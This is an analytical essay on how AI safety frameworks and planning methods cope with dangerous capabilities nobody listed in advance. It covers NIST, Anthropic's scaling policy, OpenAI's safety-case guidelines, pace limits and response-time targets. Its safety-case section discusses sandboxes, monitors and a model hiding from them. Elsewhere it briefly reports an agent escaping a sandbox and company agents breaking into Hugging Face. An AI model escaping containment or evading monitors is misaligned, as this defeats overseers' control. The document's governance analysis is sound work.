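The NIST framework extends beyond known hazards. Under "measure", subcategory 3.1 calls for approaches, staff and documentation to "regularly identify and track existing, unanticipated, and emergent AI risks". Subcategory 3.2 calls for organisations to consider ways of tracking risks that are "difficult to assess using currently available measurement techniques".

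Subcategory 2.3 under "manage" calls for procedures "to respond to and recover from a previously unknown risk when it is identified". Subcategory 2.4 adds mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or results are inconsistent with their intended use.

The framework mostly lists activities rather than known hazards, and one of those activities is searching for new hazards. An organisation can include that search in its target profile, find that it does too little of it, and plan to do more.

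It is harder to score an organisation's search for unlisted capabilities. An auditor could mark subcategory 3.1 as met after seeing a written procedure, a named employee and meeting minutes, none of which shows whether the search would find anything. Subcategory 2.3 applies only once someone has identified a risk, so an organisation that finds nothing complies without doing anything. Subcategory 3.2 requires only that the organisation has considered the matter.

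A company could better score how well it handles unlisted capabilities by counting the hours it spends on open-ended testing, the unlisted capabilities it finds, and the days between each discovery and a decision. It could also test its testers by having one team fine-tune a copy of the model on ten unusual skills and asking another team to find them without knowing what they are. If the second team found seven, its score would be 70%, though natural capabilities may be harder to find than planted ones.

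Ecologists have a method for estimating how many fish they have not caught, and a company could borrow it. Two teams search the same model separately. If one finds 12 unlisted abilities, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists, the estimated total is

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the teams have found 16, so about four remain. But this estimate assumes that the teams search independently. If they think alike and all 10 of the second team's discoveries are also on the first team's list, the estimated total falls to 12 and none seem to remain, even if both teams have missed the same capabilities. So although a poor score is good evidence that the search is weak, a perfect score is much weaker evidence that it is complete.

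### One test for five frameworks

Suppose a developer unexpectedly discovers that a model it already sells can work out a series of legal trades that would crash the government bond market. The model does not need to hack anything, deceive anyone or make a weapon, so this ability falls outside the dangers that developers usually list. The table shows which clause in each framework comes closest to covering it.

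| Framework | Closest clause | Who decides | How soon | Is action required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, January 2023 | Respond to a previously unknown risk | Whoever the organisation appoints | No deadline | No, the framework is voluntary |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Give an overall assessment of risk in each Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Every three to six months | A report is required, but no safeguard or pause |
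| OpenAI, April 2025 | Add a category after a broad risk assessment | Company leadership, advised by a safety group | No deadline, but a fast track for urgent cases | Only after the company adds thresholds |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Keep looking for other areas of severe risk | The company's own governance bodies | No deadline | Only after the company adds a critical level |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Identify systemic risks beyond the four it specifies | The developer, subject to questions from the AI Office | Before release, and within a reasonable time after new evidence | Yes, for signatories, if the risk is systemic |

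The EU code comes closest to passing. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also requires a structured process for identifying others, including risks to public security and to society as a whole. A developer must then judge whether each risk it identifies is acceptable, just as it must for the four named ones. The code rests on the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model and fine one that refuses.

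Even so, the developer identifies the risks. If nobody at the company thinks of trying bond trades, the list will omit them, and the AI Office may have no reason to ask. Unlike the other frameworks, the code can force action on a danger that somebody has noticed, but it can't guarantee that anyone will notice it.

OpenAI's framework has a different problem because it sets thresholds only for "tracked categories", and a danger must be measurable, as well as plausible and severe, to become one. Nobody is likely to have built a test for crashing bond markets, so that ability would probably start as a "research category", which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. This is sensible for a danger that develops slowly, but if the ability appeared suddenly, OpenAI would be designing a test while customers were already using the model. OpenAI's promised revision of the framework concerns training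 and may not change this.

Outside the subcategories of its framework, NIST recommends that organisations safely stop development and deployment when catastrophic risks are present. This advice is not limited to listed risks, so it would cover the bond trades, but it is voluntary.

Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December, still lists version 3.4 as current. That version has thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research. It also requires Anthropic to explain how it chooses which catastrophic risks to assess. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", which could cover a crash in the bond market.

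The public might not hear about the discovery for almost seven months, because each Risk Report can leave out events from the 30 days before publication and the next report may come six months later. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis sooner if it releases a much more capable model, but not if it discovers something new about a model it has already analysed. If the model were still internal, Anthropic might leave it out of the next report, because internal models are in scope only if they pose greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

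Anthropic could still act the same day, as it chose to do over Mythos Preview's hacking ability. But a company can revise its framework often without changing its list of dangers much. Since the Mythos Preview decision, Anthropic has revised its policy three times without adding a threshold for cyberattacks. Version 2.2 listed cyber operations among the capabilities that needed more investigation, but the current version has no such list.

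### Anthropic's two targets

According to GovAI, Anthropic committed in the first version of its policy to pause development and deployment if it could not implement the required safeguards before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In terms of conditional gap analysis, Anthropic would not proceed until its safeguards, S, met the target.

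Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that target with two. The first is Anthropic's own plan, which it expects to carry out regardless of what other companies do. The second is a set of recommendations that the whole industry would have to follow to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic works to close the gap between S and its own plan. It discloses the gap between S and the recommendations in its Risk Reports, but does not promise to close it.

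The two targets can differ widely. If a model could help experts create new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detecting such threats. It recommends that companies across the industry make a strong argument that even well-funded groups are unlikely to get round a model's safeguards or cause catastrophe with stolen weights. A company could carry out Anthropic's whole plan and still be unable to make that argument.

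The Risk Reports also give less weight to whether a model has crossed a threshold. They assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. This suits ambiguous evidence, like the biology results, because a report can describe doubts that a yes-or-no threshold would hide. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, acknowledges a limitation of its misalignment assessment, which is that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". The chatbot company could not record such a warning in its five-point ratings.

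The new recommendations also ask for arguments about outcomes instead of lists of controls. For example, once AI has automated or greatly accelerated AI research, a developer should show that no user will become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. That standard isn't limited to weapons, so a developer whose model could crash the bond market would have trouble meeting it. It is the part of the policy best suited to unlisted capabilities, but it is also one of the recommendations that Anthropic does not commit to following on its own.

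### Why Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause

Anthropic gives two main reasons for the change. First, it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a future threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. Second, the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace of AI development, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic said this situation "has not yet arisen" but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

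The second reason depends on whether the risk a pause removes, from the company's own next model, is larger than the risk it may add from everyone else's. If it is larger, the company should pause even if nobody joins it. An example is the danger that its own model will break out of a test. If it is smaller, an unconditional promise to pause would make the world less safe. Anthropic's argument shows that this second case is possible, which is a good reason for an exception but a weaker reason for dropping the promise in cases where a pause would clearly help.

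Two conditional commitments remain for "highly capable" models, Anthropic's term for those that cross the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards match theirs.

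Neither commitment seems likely to apply soon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), so a clear lead is unusual. The other commitment lapses if even one competitor is careless, or too secretive for anyone to tell whether it is careful. No rule in the policy requires a delay in a close race with uneven standards, which is the situation that worries Anthropic.

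In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the change to version 3.0 broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions, and that its basic design principle is flexibility. Applied to gap analysis, his objection is that an action plan needs consequences for missed deadlines. Under version 3.0, a company that falls short of the recommendations has to say so in its next report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who are responsible for the company's plans, then decide whether that is good enough.

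Defenders can reply that the old promise was never as firm as it looked. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. GovAI's preference for honesty about constraints is also reasonable. But even a promise that a company can break constrains it somewhat, because breaking it is embarrassing. Safety staff can point to that embarrassment when a product team wants to go ahead. Without the promise, they have to argue each case on the merits, often with uncertain evidence.

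The current policy has some substitutes for that pressure. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, must both approve if the company justifies going ahead mainly by comparing its risks with those of other companies. This is a useful check on the "boiling frog" problem. At least 200 employees must also receive the unredacted Risk Report, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously. These measures make it harder to hide a gap, but they don't require Anthropic to close it.

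### Crossing the automated-research threshold

In November 2026, Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold for automated research. It announced this in a filing for its stock-market listing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), which quotes the filing, found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It did not consider Claude Mythos 5.2, released the day before the filing, to have met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

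Acting on an expectation is a better way to handle surprise, because an expectation can give warning earlier than benchmarks do. Benchmarks measure finished models, so by the time they show faster progress, the research behind it is already done. Anthropic admitted in the same series of filings that it had previously recognised an acceleration only after it happened.

The case also supports Anthropic's doubts about binary thresholds. In April and again in July, the company reworded its test for whether the rate of AI progress had doubled, and it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In August it reported that leading indicators pointed to a speed-up of less than a factor of two. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of that report. No one can measure the speed-up precisely enough to justify treating 1.97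 as safe and 2.00 as crossing the threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, almost four months before Anthropic's announcement, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

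Once Anthropic crosses the threshold, it plans to record all critical AI development work, use AI to check the records, pursue ambitious security research and systematically test its models' behaviour. The plan does not call for a pause. The policy also requires an outside review of any heavily redacted report that covers a highly capable model. Anthropic has not identified any current model as meeting the threshold, so it is unclear whether that requirement applies yet.

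A policy based on disclosure works only if outsiders can see enough to object. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had a legitimate concern that the information could speed up other developers. Having an outside reviewer who has seen the evidence is much better than having none, but readers still have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

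The terms of a review also matter, because a company that can block a review is most likely to do so when the review is most critical. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. They expect different terms in future, which would help.

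### A delay that no rule required

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

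This is evidence against the strongest version of the critics' case. Anthropic saw a gap and held back the model while working on the gap, even though no incident had forced it to. Investors did not seem to mind, since the shares rose about 7% when the market opened, although share prices move for many reasons. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing all AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that companies need to slow down enough to develop it safely.

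The company also chose the length of the delay and will judge for itself whether the work is finished. Public pressure may have contributed to the delay. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that a statement about Anthropic's risk-taking, signed by more than 1,000 people, came out twelve days before Amodei's announcement.

Like the policy, Amodei's other proposal separates a recommendation from a company plan. Amodei suggests that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to build the next one. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days, less than a quarter of the shorter figure. That may be a reasonable first step for one company in a race, but most of the gap between having no wait and the recommended wait would remain.

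Anthropic also already knew that weight security and alignment were problems, and had people working on them. A delay over the bond trades would be harder to get, because somebody would first have to discover the ability and then persuade the chief executive that it was worth losing six weeks.

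## What other planning methods allow for surprise?

Military planners, water engineers and nuclear regulators have also had to prepare for events they could not list. We can compare their methods with newer ones from AI developers by asking how each would help a company that discovers that a model it already sells can work out trades that would crash the government bond market. A good method should give that company something useful to do the same day.

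### Watching a plan's assumptions

James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed assumption-based planning, a five-step method for finding out how an existing plan could go wrong. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a summary of Dewar's book, traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders failed to anticipate or had forgotten they were making.

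| Step | What the planners do | Example from the chatbot company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the assumptions behind the plan | "Our four listed dangers are the only serious ones" |
| 2 | Pick those that the plan depends on and that a plausible event could break | A customer could find a fifth danger |
| 3 | Choose signposts, the early signs that an assumption is failing | Customers start using the model for tasks nobody tested |
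| 4 | Take shaping actions, which help keep the assumption true | Pay testers to look for a fifth danger |
| 5 | Take hedging actions, in case it fails anyway | Build a way to cut off some uses of the model quickly |

An assumption is "load-bearing" if the plan depends on it and "vulnerable" if events could break it. Mind Tools, a management training company, gives the example of planning for a specific date, which may be a very vulnerable assumption. The chatbot company's forecast that it will reach its biology threshold in a year is both load-bearing and vulnerable.

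Nobody had thought of bond trading, but the company had written down that its list might be incomplete, so it had a hedge ready. On the day of the discovery, it can cut off financial uses of the model while it investigates.

The hedge has to be very general, though, so it may not fit the danger. Cutting off access, for example, would not repair a broken cipher. Planners can also miss an assumption, though they are probably less likely to miss an assumption than a danger, because they can go through a written plan line by line. Someone who reviewed OpenAI's hacking tests this way before July might have found the assumption that each agent would work alone.

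*Beyond ABP as a post-planning tool* (Dewar, 2009) says that assumption-based planning (ABP) fills a "relatively narrow niche" of testing and improving plans. ABP therefore can't replace gap analysis, but a company could use it to test and improve a target profile before adopting that profile.

### Switching between prepared courses of action

Planners face "deep uncertainty" when they cannot agree on how likely different futures are. For such cases, *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) proposes a plan with a long-term vision, a few actions to take now, and a framework for choosing later ones.

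The framework assumes that conditions will eventually change so much that any given action no longer meets its objective. Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019) call this point an adaptation tipping point in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*. Planners estimate the tipping points in advance and work out which actions could take over at each one. They often draw the routes like a metro map, with time or changing conditions along one axis. They also choose signals that will indicate when to switch.

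Suppose a dike protects a town until the sea has risen 40 centimetres, and a storm barrier would take 15 years to build. If the sea rises one centimetre a year, the town has to start building when the rise reaches 25 centimetres, or 10 centimetres if the sea rises two centimetres a year. The engineers can agree on these rules even if they disagree about which rate is more likely.

An AI developer could define its tipping points by the failure of its safeguards. The chatbot company takes nine hours to review a suspicious account, so the review stops being enough once somebody can cause serious harm in less than nine hours. This tipping point doesn't name a capability. On the day of the discovery, the company would see that its filter wouldn't stop the bond trades, because they are legal and look like ordinary finance questions. The map would already show the next course of action, perhaps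 limiting financial work to customers whose identity the company has checked. Staff would have compared the options months earlier, when there was no crisis.

The method works best when conditions change slowly. A 40-centimetre rise in sea level happens gradually, but a new model might pass two tipping points in one release, before the next safeguard is ready. Planners can check for this by simulation. *Adapt or Perish*, a review of planning under deep uncertainty, describes running a policy through many scenarios to find the combinations of conditions in which it fails. A developer could include scenarios with sudden jumps in capability, although the scenario writers would still have to imagine the right ones.

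A map also shows which actions cannot be undone. Once a developer publishes its model's weights, it can no longer take any action that relies on controlling access, and it is helpful to see this before deciding to publish.

### Arguing that a system is safe

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage AI companies to write and share safety cases, and that governments consider using them to check compliance with future regulation.

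A safety case requires the developer to give positive reasons for thinking the system is safe, and a reviewer can reject the argument because something is missing. In gap analysis, by contrast, a developer can go ahead when it finds no gap, so overlooking a danger makes approval easier.

In guidelines published in September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" for training runs. It admitted it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings emergent complexity.

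*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), a Chinese news report, describes OpenAI's procedure for frontier reinforcement learning runs. Before a run starts or continues, the team writes a case explaining how it trains the model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. Another employee then writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new finding, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, the company should immediately activate a plan to pause all affected training.

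This last rule is the most useful one for surprises. Staff who find an unlisted capability only have to show that the argument for continuing may no longer hold, not that the capability is dangerous. OpenAI's guidelines cover training, so they would not apply to the bond trades, which somebody found in a model already on sale. A similar case for release would require the company to repair the argument or restrict the model.

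Whether a safety case escapes the problem of unlisted capabilities depends on what the argument has to cover. A simple case for a training run might have three claims:

1. The sandbox keeps the model away from the internet.
2. If the model gets out, monitors will raise an alarm.
3. Staff will stop the run before it does serious harm.

None of these claims is about biology or finance, so the safety case covers many dangers that nobody has listed. But the first claim assumes a limit on the model's hacking ability, and the second assumes that the model can't hide from the monitors. The developer still has to test for capabilities that could defeat its safeguards, but there are far fewer of these than capabilities that could cause harm.

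The developer also has to check whether one capability could defeat several safeguards. If the sandbox and the monitors each have a 10% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time. If the same hacking skill defeats both, they could fail together up to 10% of the time.

A safety case for releasing a model is much harder to make because the danger may be in the model's answers. A sandbox doesn't help when a paying customer asks for a trading strategy and the model provides one. The developer would have to argue that none of the model's answers could help someone do great damage, which requires either a complete list of dangers or a sweeping claim it cannot support. Here the safety case mostly moves the problem into its assumptions, which reviewers can at least see and challenge.

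The guidelines also have weaknesses in practice. The monitoring they describe should catch nearly all *known* types of misalignment, which leaves out new ones. Training should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, but this rule would probably not have stopped OpenAI's hacking test in June, because staff responded to the alert and let the test continue. The reviewers also work for the company that wants to train the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) say in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a promise to write a viable safety case is easier to game than a numerical limit.

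### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also use a staged release, which limits how many people can use a model while it is still poorly understood. The developer's own staff use the model first, then a small group of outsiders, then everyone. The developer looks for problems at each stage before moving to the next, and can still withdraw the model. Anthropic in effect stopped at the second stage with Mythos Preview.

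Suppose one user in 5,000 would come across the bond trades in a month of ordinary use, and the company expects to have a million users eventually. With 100 users in the first stage, the chance that anyone finds the trades in a month is 2%. With 10,000 in the second, it is 86%. If a user reports the trades, the company can withdraw the model while 99% of its intended users are still waiting for access. Staged release works here even though nobody at the company thought of bond trading, so it is one of the few ways to find a capability without naming it first.

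But a user who finds a very profitable trade has a good reason to keep quiet about it. The early users may also be unrepresentative. Anthropic's partners could use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity work, so they were unlikely to discover anything about bonds. Withdrawing a model has limits too, because users keep what they have already learned. Withdrawal also gets harder over time, as customers build the model into their own products and would lose money without it.

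### Limiting the pace of growth

Developers could also slow down to make large surprises less likely. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*.

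*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the two principles of Altman and Brockman's proposal. Developers would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) can become relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as a shared measure, and think the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

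OpenAI's proposal doesn't give a number for the first limit, or specify who would check it and what would happen to a company that broke it. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh for something OpenAI presents as a starting point, but a company can't break the first limit until it has a number.

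A pace limit helps mainly before an unexpected capability is discovered. Each model stays in use for longer before a stronger one replaces it, so testers and users have more time to find what it can do, and a given safety margin lasts longer. When a capability is discovered, a shared limit could also make it easier for a developer to stop, because competitors could not use the time to pull far ahead. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a sandbox, and it described the competitive disadvantage as real.

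Jared Kaplan of Anthropic supports sharing the data but objects to the measure. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used, which compare the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
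| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. A loss limit would need an upper bound to prevent surprises.

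Kaplan also worries that a cap would push developers towards smaller pretrained models and more reinforcement learning, which could be less safe. This objection is strong because the cap could shift growth to the stage of training where loss gives the least warning. Kaplan would instead score a model's capabilities after all training, check whether it can get past the systems that monitor it, and track how much AI speeds up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the numbers.

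The objections may be better reasons to add other limits than to drop the cap on perplexity. Ivanov estimates that the cap could at most halve the speed of progress, if results from open-weight models also hold for the leading companies. That would still be a large slowdown. Larsen and colleagues think a cap would be worth having if a reasonable third party judged compliance, even though companies could game it. In their deliberately silly example, a model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity.

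Caps raise another problem that matters more for planning. While a cap lasts, researchers will keep finding better training methods that their companies aren't yet allowed to use. Suppose they accumulate eight months' worth of normal progress in a year. If the cap then ends overnight, the next model could gain all eight months of progress at once, so a policy meant to prevent jumps would have caused one. Something similar may have happened by accident at OpenAI in 2026, if gw is right that the company applied two years of delayed pretraining research at once.

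Larsen and colleagues reply that the delay is still worthwhile unless the harm from faster progress later outweighs the time gained. Developers could raise the limit gradually, or limit research on training methods as well. Gradual increases seem easier to enforce, since an auditor can check a finished model more easily than a researcher's ideas.

One country may not be able to keep a limit in place for long enough. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that making the risk very small would probably require an international agreement, because it would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States' lead over China.

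### Targets for the ability to respond

Gap analysis can use these ideas if a company sets targets for how well it responds to a surprise. The company needs to finish responding before serious harm occurs:

time to detect + time to decide + time to restrict access < time to harm

The company can measure and improve everything on the left without knowing what the capability will be. The figures below for the chatbot company are invented.

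| Ability to respond | Present value | Target | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from the first sign of a new dangerous capability to a report to the head of safety | 21 days | 3 days | 18 days |
| Authority to stop the model | Chief executive only, who takes about 2 days to decide | A duty officer at any hour, who decides within 1 hour | No duty officer; 47 hours |
| Time to restrict access after a decision | 9 hours | 15 minutes | 8 hours 45 minutes |
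| Share of deployments the company can reverse | 70% | 95% | 25 percentage points |

The full response now takes more than 23 days and would take a little over three days if the company met its targets. Nearly 90% of that improvement would come from faster detection, so the company should work on detection before a better off switch, although the switch may be the easiest thing to build.

A Japanese report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes a mechanism that stops the output of models in OpenAI's research systems within 35 seconds of an order. But in July, OpenAI took at least a week after the break-in at Hugging Face to find out that its own agents were responsible, so nobody would have given the order during that week. The newer system also stops work automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. This helps with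 detection, which was the slower part of the response in July.

The last row of the table needs a different kind of work. Suppose 25% of the company's deployments run through resellers whose contracts require a month's notice, and 5% run on customers' own machines. A lawyer can renegotiate the contracts. The company might leave the 5% as they are, but it should then give those customers only models it has had long experience with.

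Developers should also track their own uses of a model, because withdrawing a faulty model achieves little if its successor was trained on its output. OpenAI's guidelines call for a training process that can identify every downstream use of a misaligned model, such as writing training data or grading other models, so that staff can remove the effects. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) mentions this only briefly.

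The company can then rehearse its response. For example, a tester could hand the duty officer a file at 2 a.m. on a Sunday that describes a fictional capability and includes some evidence for it. The officer has to decide what to do and, if necessary, cut off access on a copy of the service that carries only test traffic. The company times each step. It can also test detection by planting a few suspicious conversations in its logs and seeing who reports them.

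The company should keep running drills after a few good results, because even after ten successes in a row, the true failure rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After 30 successes, it could still be as high as about 10%. Drills should also include false alarms. Without them, an officer who learns to shut the model down every time will do well in drills but cause needless disruption on a real shift.

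### Where response targets fail

Even the improved response takes three days, and a trader who learns of the bond trades in the morning could crash the market by the afternoon. The company would have to detect the danger within minutes, which probably requires an automatic monitor. Somebody has to specify what the monitor should detect, and the framework does not cover unlisted capabilities. A general monitor that flags unusual behaviour might help, but it would also flag many customers who are doing something new and harmless.

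The targets work better for slower harms. Making a biological weapon takes time and laboratory work, so a three-day response could come long before an attack. But restricting access would not be enough, because the attacker might already have the instructions. The company would also have to find out who had asked for them and tell the authorities. It should therefore add a target for the share of past conversations it can search, and balance this against its customers' privacy.

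A company that publishes a model's weights would miss most of the targets, because it could reverse almost no deployments. That row is useful only if the company fills it in before deciding to publish.

The table also can't show whether the people with authority will use it. A drill interrupts a few minutes of test traffic, while a real shutdown might drive away the company's largest customer, so the duty officer may hesitate, or call the chief executive, who may prefer to wait for more evidence. Hesitation does less harm if access ends by default after an hour unless a named executive signs a statement that it is safe to continue. The executive might sign too easily, but there would be a written record of the decision.

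An outside evaluator could make that harder to do quietly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists Amodei's proposals for legislation, which include requiring AI companies to have evaluators inside with employee-like access. Such an evaluator could see the alert at the same time as the duty officer, but would need the legal power to stop the model if the company refused to.
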